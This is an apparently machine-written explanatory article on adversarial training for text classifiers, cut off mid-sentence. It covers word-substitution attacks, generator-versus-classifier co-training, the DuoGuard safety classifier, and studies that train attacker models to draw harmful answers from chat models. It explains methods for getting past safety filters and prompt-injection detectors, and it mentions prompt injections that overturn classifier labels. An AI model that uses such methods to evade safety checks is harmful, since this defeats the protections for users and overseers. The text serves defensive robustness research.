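# Training a text generator to attack a classifier, and training the classifier on what it writes

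## Classifiers, adversarial text and adversarial training

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. People can often make it choose the wrong label by rewording the text while keeping its meaning. One remedy is to train a second model, a text generator, to write rewordings that the classifier mislabels, and then fine-tune the classifier (continue its training) on those rewordings with the correct labels. This is a form of adversarial training, a family of methods that researchers developed largely in image recognition and later applied to language.

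A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative computes a probability for each label and outputs the more probable one. Engineers usually build one by taking a language model that has already learned general English, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and fine-tuning it on labelled reviews. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Jin, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, a public collection of reviews that average 215 words, and their classifier labelled 90.9% of the test reviews correctly. The best fine-tuned classifier in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reaches 96.5% on IMDB.

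A wrong label on a film review does little harm, but similar classifiers protect other systems. Platforms use toxicity filters to decide which comments to publish. Prompt-injection detectors screen web pages and messages for hidden instructions before a language model processes them, and detectors of machine-written text flag essays or reviews that a person probably did not write. In each case, the author of the text may want a particular wrong answer and may keep rewording the text until the classifier gives it.

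General-purpose language models now do some of this classification from a written instruction, without fine-tuning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B when they were used to label spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Size alone does not make such a model robust. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy in labelling sentiment fell from 93.0% to 47.5% when researchers appended a prompt injection, a passage meant to override the model's instructions, to each text. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%. These figures do not measure resistance to rewording.

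### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text that a classifier labels wrongly even though the correct label is clear to a careful reader. Jin and colleagues give this sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When they changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the classifier's label flipped from negative to positive, although the sentence still clearly criticizes the film.

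*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) warns about edits such as changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". The classifier's answer changes here too, but it should, because the sentiment has changed. This edit changes one word and the earlier edit changes three, so counting changed words cannot distinguish an adversarial example from a text whose correct label has changed.

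This problem is mostly absent for images. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, which leaves the true label unchanged. Words are discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "great" to "awful", and even the smallest possible change may reverse the meaning. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) gives another difference, which is that language models are sensitive to tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it.

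Classifiers also make the opposite mistake, keeping their answer when a small edit changes the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make such edits, for instance turning a disappointed IMDB review into an admiring one while keeping most of its wording. Across ten datasets, models lost up to 25% in performance on the edited examples. Training a classifier only to ignore small changes could make this worse, so any method that generates text needs some check that the old label still holds (label preservation).

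Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on adversarial examples of a stated kind, and it can vary widely from one kind to another. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 78.0%, a robust accuracy of 58.2% under an attack called A2T, and a robust accuracy of 26.0% under TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues. Many papers report the attack success rate instead. If the attacker starts only from texts that the classifier gets right, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of its attempts in that experiment, so the classifier's robust accuracy was 0.780 × (1 − 0.667), or 26.0%.

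### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for classifier weights that make the average loss small on the training texts. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Adversarial training replaces each text by the worst variant of it that an attacker may submit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down for images as a min–max problem. Adapted to text it reads:

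$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $(x,y)$ is a text with its correct label, drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of texts that the classifier will meet. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs; in practice the training set stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.
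- $S(x)$ is the allowed set, meaning all the variants of $x$ open to the attacker, and $x'$ is one of them.
- $L(\theta, x', y)$ is the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$ on the variant $x'$, scored against the original label $y$.

Suppose a positive review has three allowed rewordings, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 on them. The losses are 0.05, 0.36 and 1.61. The inner maximum is 1.61, and the outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it, along with the largest loss for every other review.

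For images, Mądry and colleagues let $S$ contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. For text, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines $S(x)$ as every text that a given kind of edit can produce from $x$ and that passes a list of yes-or-no tests, such as "the replacement is the same part of speech" or "the two sentences are close in meaning according to a sentence encoder". The label $y$ in the formula stays the same, so if the tests accept "awful" as a substitute for "great", the objective trains the classifier on a false label.

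The tests also affect how vulnerable a classifier looks. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with different allowed sets. The search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when substitutes came from near neighbours in a table of word embeddings (vectors that represent words), and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a lexical database. A classifier's accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the allowed set is also reported.

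The formula is appealing because a small loss at the true inner maximum would guarantee that no text in $S(x)$ fools the classifier. In practice, people minimise an objective that takes less computation. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add the loss on the original text to the loss on one adversarial variant, with equal weight, which keeps ordinary reviews in the training data. The variant is only the worst text that some attack found, and its loss may be far below the true maximum, so a small loss on it doesn't guarantee that every other text in $S(x)$ fails to fool the classifier.

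### Approximating the inner maximum

If a review has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For a 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word, that is about $10^{34}$, which is too many to check. Researchers have avoided checking them all in three ways.

Word-substitution search tries replacements a few at a time, queries the classifier after each, and keeps the ones that most worsen its prediction. The result is a text that a person can read and check.

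Embedding perturbation makes a small change directly to the vectors that represent words inside the classifier. These vectors are continuous, so gradient methods from image recognition work on them, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any real text.

The remaining method is to train a generator, a language model that takes the review and writes a variant of it in a single pass. Training rewards variants that the classifier gets wrong, so much of the search happens during training and little is needed for each new review.

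TextFooler is the standard example of search. It works on one review as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out function words such as "the".
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from an embedding table built to place synonyms together, and discard those with a different part of speech.
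3. Put each candidate into the review, discard it if a sentence encoder rates the new text too far from the old one, and query the classifier on the rest.
4. If some candidate flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and move to the next word in the ranking.

Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words before replacing them. On short film reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order instead, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

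BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, keeps this outline and changes the source of the substitutes. It masks words rather than deleting them to rank them, and then takes candidates from BERT's own predictions of which words would fit at that position, given the whole sentence. The candidates therefore suit the context better than entries from a fixed table. They do not always suit the meaning, because BERT finds "good" and "bad" about equally plausible in many sentences, and for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. Their comparison on IMDB, against a BERT classifier with 90.9% clean accuracy, also includes an older genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best:

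| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Classifier queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

The table gives a fair idea of how much effort these attacks take, but it does not settle which search method is best. The attacks also differ in their allowed sets, and the genetic search was tested on only 50 reviews, against 1,000 for the others.

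### The cost of search

Every query is a full run of the classifier. Ranking the words takes roughly one query per word, and each replacement then takes one query per surviving candidate, so attacking a review of a couple of hundred words can take hundreds or thousands of queries. Yoo and colleagues measured averages from 55 to 62,346 queries per Yelp review, depending on the search method and the set of allowed replacements. Using more queries does not always raise the success rate much. With HowNet substitutes, a search that ranks words first succeeded on 92.3% of reviews with 344 queries each, and the method that used the most queries reached 96.6% with about 180 times as many.

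TextFooler's demands are manageable when testing a finished classifier on a thousand reviews, but much harder to meet in adversarial training. Generating one variant of each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million queries. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews; at that rate, the whole training set would take five days. The set of variants also becomes outdated, because the worst variants change as the classifier trains. Jin and colleagues tried a simpler version: they collected successful attacks once, added them to the training data, retrained BERT from scratch and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, but the classifier was still wrong on about four reviews in five.

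Yoo and Qi developed a faster search, A2T. It ranks all the words with a single gradient computation instead of one query per word, and checks similarity of meaning with a lighter model. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. They also attacked only 20% of the training set in each pass and generated the variants once per pass rather than before every update of the weights.

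Once trained, Xu and colleagues' generator took 0.03 seconds per variant on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens, against 1 second for TextFooler's search. The generator has to be trained only once for a given classifier. If training took a full day (an assumed figure, for scale), the generator's total time would fall below TextFooler's after about 90,000 reviews, and Xu and colleagues had 407,298 in their training set. For a few hundred reviews, search would still be much faster overall.

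### What the attacker can see

Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on their access to the classifier. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) makes the usual distinction between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the classifier's outputs, gradients and weights, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the outputs. TextFooler and BERT-Attack count as black-box, though both need the classifier's score for the correct label. An attacker who sees only the predicted label, such as "positive" or "negative", cannot rank words the way these methods do, and Xu and colleagues think most real attackers are in this position.

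Xu and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean that the attacker needs the classifier only while training the generator. The trained generator then writes variants without querying the classifier, so an operator who watches for bursts of near-identical submissions would see none during the attack itself.

A defender hardening their own classifier has full access to it, and can give a simulated attacker the same white-box access. A2T needs this access to compute gradients, and Xu and colleagues' generator needs it during training. But a generator trained against one version of the classifier learns to exploit that version's mistakes. Fine-tuning the classifier on the generator's output removes some of those mistakes, so the generator needs more training before it can attack the classifier effectively again.

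## How the generator and the classifier are trained in turns

A defender can keep hardening a classifier through co-training, which means updating the generator and the classifier in turn, each against the latest version of the other.

### The alternating algorithm

For a classifier of film reviews, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune the classifier on clean, labelled reviews. As the generator, take a language model that can already paraphrase, and keep a frozen copy of it (the reference model).
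2. Draw a batch of clean reviews with their labels, and have the generator write several variants of each.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability it gives to the original label. Discard variants that fail the checks on label preservation and fluency.
4. With the classifier frozen, update the generator so that it becomes more likely to write the variants with low recorded probabilities. Go back to step 2 for a set number of updates.
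5. Freeze the generator and have it write variants of new training reviews. Check them, and store the ones that the classifier gets wrong, each with its correct label.
6. Update the classifier on a mix of clean reviews and stored variants.
7. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy on reviews that neither model has trained on. Stop if both have levelled off or if clean accuracy has fallen too far. Otherwise go back to step 2.

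Step 4 needs a way to turn the classifier's errors into changes in the generator's weights, such as a policy gradient, which makes outputs with above-average reward more likely.

The label check has to come before the classifier update, because storing only the classifier's mistakes raises the share of false labels. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 variants and accidentally reverses the sentiment of 50. A classifier that is right on 90% of the variants misclassifies 95 of the other 950. It also classifies 45 of the 50 reversed variants correctly, but these count as mistakes because they are scored against the old label. Without a check, 45 of the 140 stored texts would have false labels, or about a third, compared with 5% of all the variants.

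### The mixing ratio

In step 6, the classifier minimises a weighted sum of its loss on a clean text $x$ and its loss on the generated variant $x'$:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\,L(\theta, x', y)$$

The mixing ratio $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the classifier trains only on clean text, to 1, where it trains only on generated text. Yoo and Qi weighted the two equally, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$.

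Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the original review and 0.20 on the rewrite, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The clean loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.105, and the adversarial loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.609. The total is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 1.609, or about 0.56. The rewrite has 30% of the weight but accounts for 87% of the loss, so the first updates mostly raise the probability of the correct label on the rewrite.

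$\alpha$ determines how much clean accuracy the classifier may give up. For example, training might produce classifier A, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.85 on the original and 0.60 on the rewrite, or classifier B, which gives it 0.55 and 0.90. At $\alpha$ = 0.3, A has the lower loss, 0.27 against 0.45. At $\alpha$ = 0.9, B has the lower loss, 0.15 against 0.48. But B's 0.55 on the original is close to the point where its label would flip, so a high $\alpha$ favours a classifier that will make more mistakes on ordinary reviews.

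An engineer can apply $\alpha$ by weighting the loss or by filling each batch with 30 variants for every 70 clean reviews. If the engineer instead adds stored variants to the training set, $\alpha$ rises as they accumulate, from 0.17 with 25,000 clean reviews and 5,000 variants to 0.29 after another 5,000 variants.

### How the game differs from a generative adversarial network

Training the generator and the classifier in turns resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. In a GAN, one network learns to produce data that another network mistakes for real data. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues train one language model to attack another. They compare their training loop with a GAN because the same score enters the two models' rewards with opposite signs.

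Unlike the second model in a GAN, which estimates whether an item is real or generated, a sentiment classifier estimates whether a review is positive or negative, regardless of its source.

| | GAN | Generator against a text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the second model's labels | The item's origin, which is always known | The original text's label, if the rewrite still deserves it |
| What earns the generator a reward | Output that passes for real data | Output that gets a wrong label |
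| Ideal end state | The second model can only guess | The classifier labels all the generator's texts correctly |
| Model that engineers usually keep | The generator | The classifier |

The generator earns nothing for a realistic review unless the classifier gets it wrong. A clumsy rewrite full of errors may earn the full reward, so training needs a separate constraint to keep the text fluent. In a GAN, much of the pressure to write fluently comes from the discriminator, because clumsiness helps it recognise generated text.

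A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Without constraints, the training loop is zero-sum on generated text, because the generator's reward is the classifier's loss. A fluency penalty breaks this equality by lowering the generator's reward without changing the classifier's loss. The departure is mild because the penalty depends only on what the generator writes, so the classifier cannot affect it and has the same best response as before. Similarly, the classifier's loss on clean text doesn't change the generator's best response, because the generator cannot affect that loss.

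Labels cause a more serious departure. Suppose the generator changes "great" to "awful" in a text labeled positive, the classifier answers "negative", and a checker then corrects the label to negative before the classifier trains. If the generator's reward still uses the old label, the generator earns a high reward and the classifier has almost no loss, but neither model learns anything about the classifier's weaknesses.

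### DuoGuard and its convergence claim

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) co-trained a generator with a safety classifier called DuoGuard, which flags harmful messages to and from chat models in English, French, German and Spanish. The classifier has 0.5 billion parameters and the generator has 8 billion. They started from about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English.

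In each round, the generator writes eight variants of every starting text in a target language, using one prompt for safe texts and another for unsafe ones. The untuned version of the generator then rates each variant's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Deng and colleagues keep variants of safe texts rated 2 or below and variants of unsafe texts rated 3 or above. They add the variants that the classifier gets wrong to its training set and retrain it from scratch. They train the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs. Each pair contains one variant that the classifier got wrong and one that it got right.

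DuoGuard's average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 74.9, against 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a classifier with sixteen times as many parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. This comparison is weak evidence of the game's effect, because the starting data included the training sets of two of the benchmarks. A better test compares DuoGuard with a copy trained on the starting data alone. In that test, one round of the game brought large gains in French, German and Spanish. But 87% of the variants from that round were not in English, so much of the gain may have come from having more text in those languages, and the adversarial selection may have added little.

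Deng and colleagues also prove that the game converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Their objective is

$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

- $p_\theta(y\mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of the variant $x'$.
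- $p_\phi$ is the generator's distribution over variants, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Against a fixed classifier, the generator's best response is to multiply the reference model's probability for each variant by $p_\theta(y\mid x')^{-1/\beta}$ and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two variants, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on one and 0.20 on the other. With $\beta = 1$, the generator writes the more misleading variant 82% of the time. This falls to 54% with $\beta = 10$ and rises to almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$.

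For any text the generator writes, the classifier's best response is to give each label a probability equal to the share of times the generator produced that text from an original with that label. This holds whether or not the label still fits the new text, so the classifier at equilibrium also learns any false labels.

The proof shows that each pair of best responses brings the two players closer to the equilibrium by a constant factor. It assumes:

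- a finite number of possible texts;
- exact best responses from both players in every round;
- a classifier that gives every label at least some minimum probability $\gamma$;
- a generator that produces every possible text with at least some minimum probability $m$ (their symbol is $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the mixing ratio);
- a $\beta$ that is "large enough".

The last two assumptions together are very restrictive. The proof requires $4/(\delta\beta\gamma^{1+1/\beta}m)$ to be below 1, where $\delta$ is a constant close to 1 when $\beta$ is large. If each of $M$ possible texts has a probability of at least $m$, then $m$ is at most $1/M$. With two labels, $\gamma$ is at most one half, so $\beta$ must exceed $8M$. For just a million possible texts, $\beta$ must exceed eight million. The generator then favours, by less than one part in a million, a text for which the classifier gives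 the correct label a probability of 0.01 over one for which it gives 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator barely attacks the classifier. By comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for a similar penalty on their attacker.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the loop may still converge at a smaller $\beta$. But the theorem does not cover the procedure that produced DuoGuard, which uses approximate gradient updates and accumulated misclassified texts. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) also claims convergence to a Nash equilibrium, for a game between a model that writes harmful prompts and the chat model that answers them.

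### Choosing a schedule

The schedule that uses the least compute trains the generator once against a frozen classifier, then fine-tunes the classifier once on the generator's output. This removes only mistakes that the original classifier made. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT once on examples found by word-substitution search, and the same attack still succeeded on most reviews. A generator trained against a frozen classifier has the same limitation, because it never trains against the retrained classifier.

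Co-training takes more compute and requires choosing how many updates each model gets per turn. With too few generator updates, the classifier trains on attacks it can already handle, and with too many, the generator specialises in a few weaknesses of one classifier version. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this choice on a chat model. They switched between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps, then removed parts of their procedure one at a time and repeated each version with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts from three public test sets that still drew a harmful answer from the defender, with the standard deviation across seeds.

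| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker without prior training | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Longer turns had slightly better averages, but with three seeds the differences are within the spread between runs. The attacker's starting strength seems to matter more. When the attacker had no prior training, the average on WildJailbreak rose by ten points and became much less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so the defender dominates early. Because almost every attack then fails, the defender's reward hardly varies and gives it little to learn from.

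The attacker can lose its signal too, if its reward is one for success and zero for failure. It then learns by comparing several attacks on the same target, so it gets no signal when all of them fail. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded this during three co-training runs with chat models. At the start, 4.2% of attacks in a typical update succeeded, and 39% of the groups of 16 attacks contained a usable comparison. By the end, the success rate was 40.1% and the share of usable groups was 89%. A text classifier can reduce this problem because its probabilities distinguish a near miss from a clear failure. DuoGuard's procedure loses this advantage by sorting variants only into right and wrong.

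The defender also has to decide what to do with old attacks. Training only on the latest ones takes less compute, but the classifier can get worse at catching earlier ones. Deng and colleagues keep every misclassified variant and retrain the classifier from scratch on old and new attacks together. Each round takes more compute as the saved attacks accumulate. An engineer can limit this by sampling a fixed number of attacks from each past round, or by testing the current classifier on the saved attacks and keeping only those that still fool it.

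Including clean text in the training mix protects clean accuracy, but that accuracy still has to be measured separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a mixing ratio of 0.5, and rewarded it for helpful answers to the harmless ones. Even so, the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the defender answered fell from 99.2% before co-training to 95.6% after co-training against an attacker with 7 billion parameters, and to 88.8% against one with 14 billion. The larger attacker also produced the safer defender, so an evaluation that used only attacks would have missed the drop in answers to harmless prompts. These figures come from a single run per attacker.

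### How the loop fails

If the classifier trains only on current attacks, it can become worse at classifying earlier ones. After a generator has moved from synonyms to misspellings, synonyms can then become effective again. Training may lead the generator back to them, and the two models may repeat the same attacks and defenses.

A small model shows how this happens even when an equilibrium exists. Let $u$ measure how far the classifier leans towards guarding against synonyms, and let $v$ measure how far the generator leans towards attacking with them. Negative values mean leaning towards misspellings instead. In each round the classifier moves towards the current attack, so $u$ increases by $0.1v$. The generator then moves away from the guarded side, so $v$ decreases by $0.1u$. The equilibrium is at $u = v = 0$, where both divide their effort evenly. From a start at $u = 0$, $v = 1$, the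 pair circles the equilibrium without settling there and comes back close to its starting point about every 63 rounds. Attack success rises and falls without any lasting improvement in the classifier.

A penalty that pulls the generator back towards the reference model damps the circling, which is how a large $\beta$ helps in the convergence proof. Storing old attacks also helps, because the classifier then responds to the generator's earlier attacks as well as its latest ones.

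The classifier can also fail by learning to flag everything. If the generator only rewrites toxic comments so that they pass a toxicity filter, every stored variant has the label "toxic". If half of the clean comments are toxic and $\alpha$ is 0.3, toxic text makes up 65% of the training weight, and the classifier can lower its loss by predicting "toxic" more often. A filter that flags every comment would have a robust accuracy of 100% on these attacks but would be useless. Generating attacks from both toxic and non-toxic comments removes this shortcut, which is one benefit of DuoGuard's separate prompts for safe and unsafe texts. The equivalent failure in a chat model is refusing every request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues included harmless requests partly to prevent it.

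The generator can fail by repeating one attack. If one opening sentence fools the classifier on almost any review, a generator rewarded only for fooling the classifier may add that sentence to every review it writes. The classifier then trains on thousands of examples of the same attack.

### Loss of attacker diversity

The most detailed measurements of this narrowing come from 2026 studies that attack chat models rather than text classifiers. In these studies, an attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. An attack therefore succeeds when it produces a harmful answer rather than a wrong label.

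Tava trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters to obtain harmful answers from Phi-4-mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained once on successful attacks. At regular intervals, the attacker also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests outside its training set. Tava converted these prompts to embeddings and measured their diversity as the average distance between prompts for the same request. At the end of training, after 24 attacker updates, diversity was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained attacker's in the three runs. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

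One plausible cause of the attacker's reduced diversity is that the defender learns to block some attacks, so the attacker has to concentrate on the fewer that still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this explanation with three further runs, each with 24 updates and a single random seed. One repeated the co-training, one repeated it with the attacker's learning rate halved, and one kept the defender frozen throughout.

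| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity kept after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with diversity below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success with that opening, updates 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
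| Success with other openings, updates 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |

The attacker's outputs also lost diversity against the frozen defender, and did so sooner than against the adapting one, so the narrowing does not require an adapting defender. In these runs, adaptation appears to have delayed it, perhaps because each defender update made the attacks the attacker was using most slightly less effective.

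The reward is a more likely source of the narrowing. Tava found that successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, starting with the first update. An attacker that learns only from successes therefore learns from a narrower set than it wrote. An opening does not need a large advantage to become dominant. Suppose 10% of attacks have an opening that succeeds 62% of the time, the rest succeed 52% of the time, and each update changes the two groups' shares in proportion to their success rates. After 24 updates, 88% of attacks would have that opening. This is a simplified calculation, not a fit to the data, and Tava did not directly measure whether updates made particular attacks more probable.

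Halving the learning rate delayed the loss of diversity, but partly because the attacker learned more slowly. After 12 updates, 16.3% of the half-rate attacker's test prompts succeeded against the untrained defender, compared with 50.0% of the co-trained attacker's. When Tava compared the runs at points where 50% to 60% of test prompts succeeded, average diversity was 0.87 in the co-trained run, 0.71 in the half-rate run and 0.64 in the frozen-defender run.

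The timing differences are uncertain because each condition has one seed. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had the same settings for their first two updates, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point. The fall in diversity is better supported because it occurred in all six runs. Its size depends partly on the measure. Attacks became longer during training, and adjusting for length raised the final values to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84. The openings and embeddings of the prompts became more alike, but different prompts for the same request stayed almost as distinct in their three-word sequences, so the attacker was not copying them word for word.

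Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, including in an experiment where the defender was a fixed model, GPT-4.1. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but most of the variation was superficial, and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suggest that the attacker would have to be rewarded directly for using different strategies. They also suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains why their co-trained defender was weaker on DAN, a set of prompts unlike those the attacker wrote.

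A generator that attacks a text classifier starts from a particular review and has to preserve that review's label, which may keep its attacks more varied. But a reward for success alone would still favour whichever kind of edit works most often, so the attacks could plausibly narrow in the same way. A defender can check for this by tracking both the success rate and the share of stored attacks that use the most common opening or edit.

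### Testing with a fresh generator

If the attack success rate falls from 60% to 15% over ten rounds of co-training, the classifier may have become more robust. The generator may also have become worse, for instance by repeating an attack that no longer works or by writing text that fails the fluency check. Or the classifier may have learned to recognise patterns in this generator's text while remaining vulnerable to other rewordings.

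A steady success rate is just as hard to interpret, because both models may be improving at the same pace. In Tava's co-trained run, the defender trained on pairs of answers. The preferred answer was a refusal for successful attacks and a helpful reply for harmless requests. In each of the last five defender updates, for all of the last 20 pairs, the defender favoured the preferred answer more than the untrained defender did. The defender had fitted its training pairs, but the attacker's prompts still succeeded against the current defender 57–65% of the time.

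Scoring the generator against an old copy of the classifier helps show whether the generator got worse or the classifier changed. If the final generator still fools the original classifier on 58% of reviews, it has not lost its ability to attack, and the fall to 15% comes from a change in the classifier. Tava scored attackers against the untrained defender for this reason. But this comparison doesn't show whether the classifier has become robust in general or has only adapted to one generator.

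For that, the defender needs to train a new generator against the hardened classifier. The test works as follows.

1. Freeze the hardened classifier.
2. Start a new generator from the original language model, not from the co-trained generator, and train it against the hardened classifier.
3. Train another new generator, with the same settings and number of updates, against the original classifier.
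4. Compare their success rates on reviews that neither generator has seen, using the same label and fluency checks.
5. Repeat both with several random seeds.

If a generator trained against the original classifier succeeds 60% of the time and a new one trained against the hardened classifier succeeds 55% of the time, co-training mostly taught the classifier to recognise the generator it was trained against. If the new generator succeeds only 20% of the time, the classifier resists this kind of generator at this training budget. A classifier that only slows the attacker down will look robust in a short test. Plotting success against the number of updates shows whether the new generator is still improving when training stops.

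A new generator can also fail because almost none of its first attempts fool the hardened classifier, which leaves it too little signal to learn from. A useful additional run trains the generator against the original classifier first, then against the hardened one. If this generator succeeds where one that started untrained did not, the earlier low success rate came from the difficult start and is little evidence of the classifier's robustness.

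Fixed benchmarks cannot replace this test. Deng and colleagues evaluated DuoGuard on six fixed collections of text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated their defenders on fixed sets of harmful prompts. Such results show how a model handles existing attacks, but not what an attacker could find after a few hundred updates against that particular model. During the test, the defender should also measure errors on unaltered text of every class, because a filter that flags everything would defeat any generator that only rewrites toxic comments.

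## How the classifier's errors reach a generator that writes words

Co-training requires the generator to become more likely to write texts that the classifier gets wrong. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss through the calculations that produced it to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Backpropagation can't get from the classifier's output back to the generator's weights, because the choice of a word lies between them.

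Suppose the generator is rewriting a film review and gives "great" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "decent" 0.1. It draws "fine". A tiny change in its weights might raise the probability of "fine" to 0.301, but the text still contains "fine", so the classifier's output doesn't change. A larger change might make the generator draw "great" instead, and the output would jump. The slope of the classifier's output with respect to the generator's weights is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, 2016) describes the same obstacle for GANs that write sequences of symbols.

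Researchers pass the classifier's errors to the generator in three ways. They can give the classifier a differentiable blend of words, treat the classifier's output as a score that the generator learns from by trial and error, or collect rewrites that fool the classifier and fine-tune the generator on them.

### Blending words with Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel-softmax is a differentiable stand-in for drawing one word. It starts from an exact method of drawing, the Gumbel-max trick: take the logarithm of each word's probability, add an independent random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and pick the word with the largest sum. Over many draws, each word comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. The randomness is now in the added numbers, which don't depend on the generator's weights, so only the picking of the largest sum still blocks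 the gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces this pick with a smooth function. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, give a formula equivalent to

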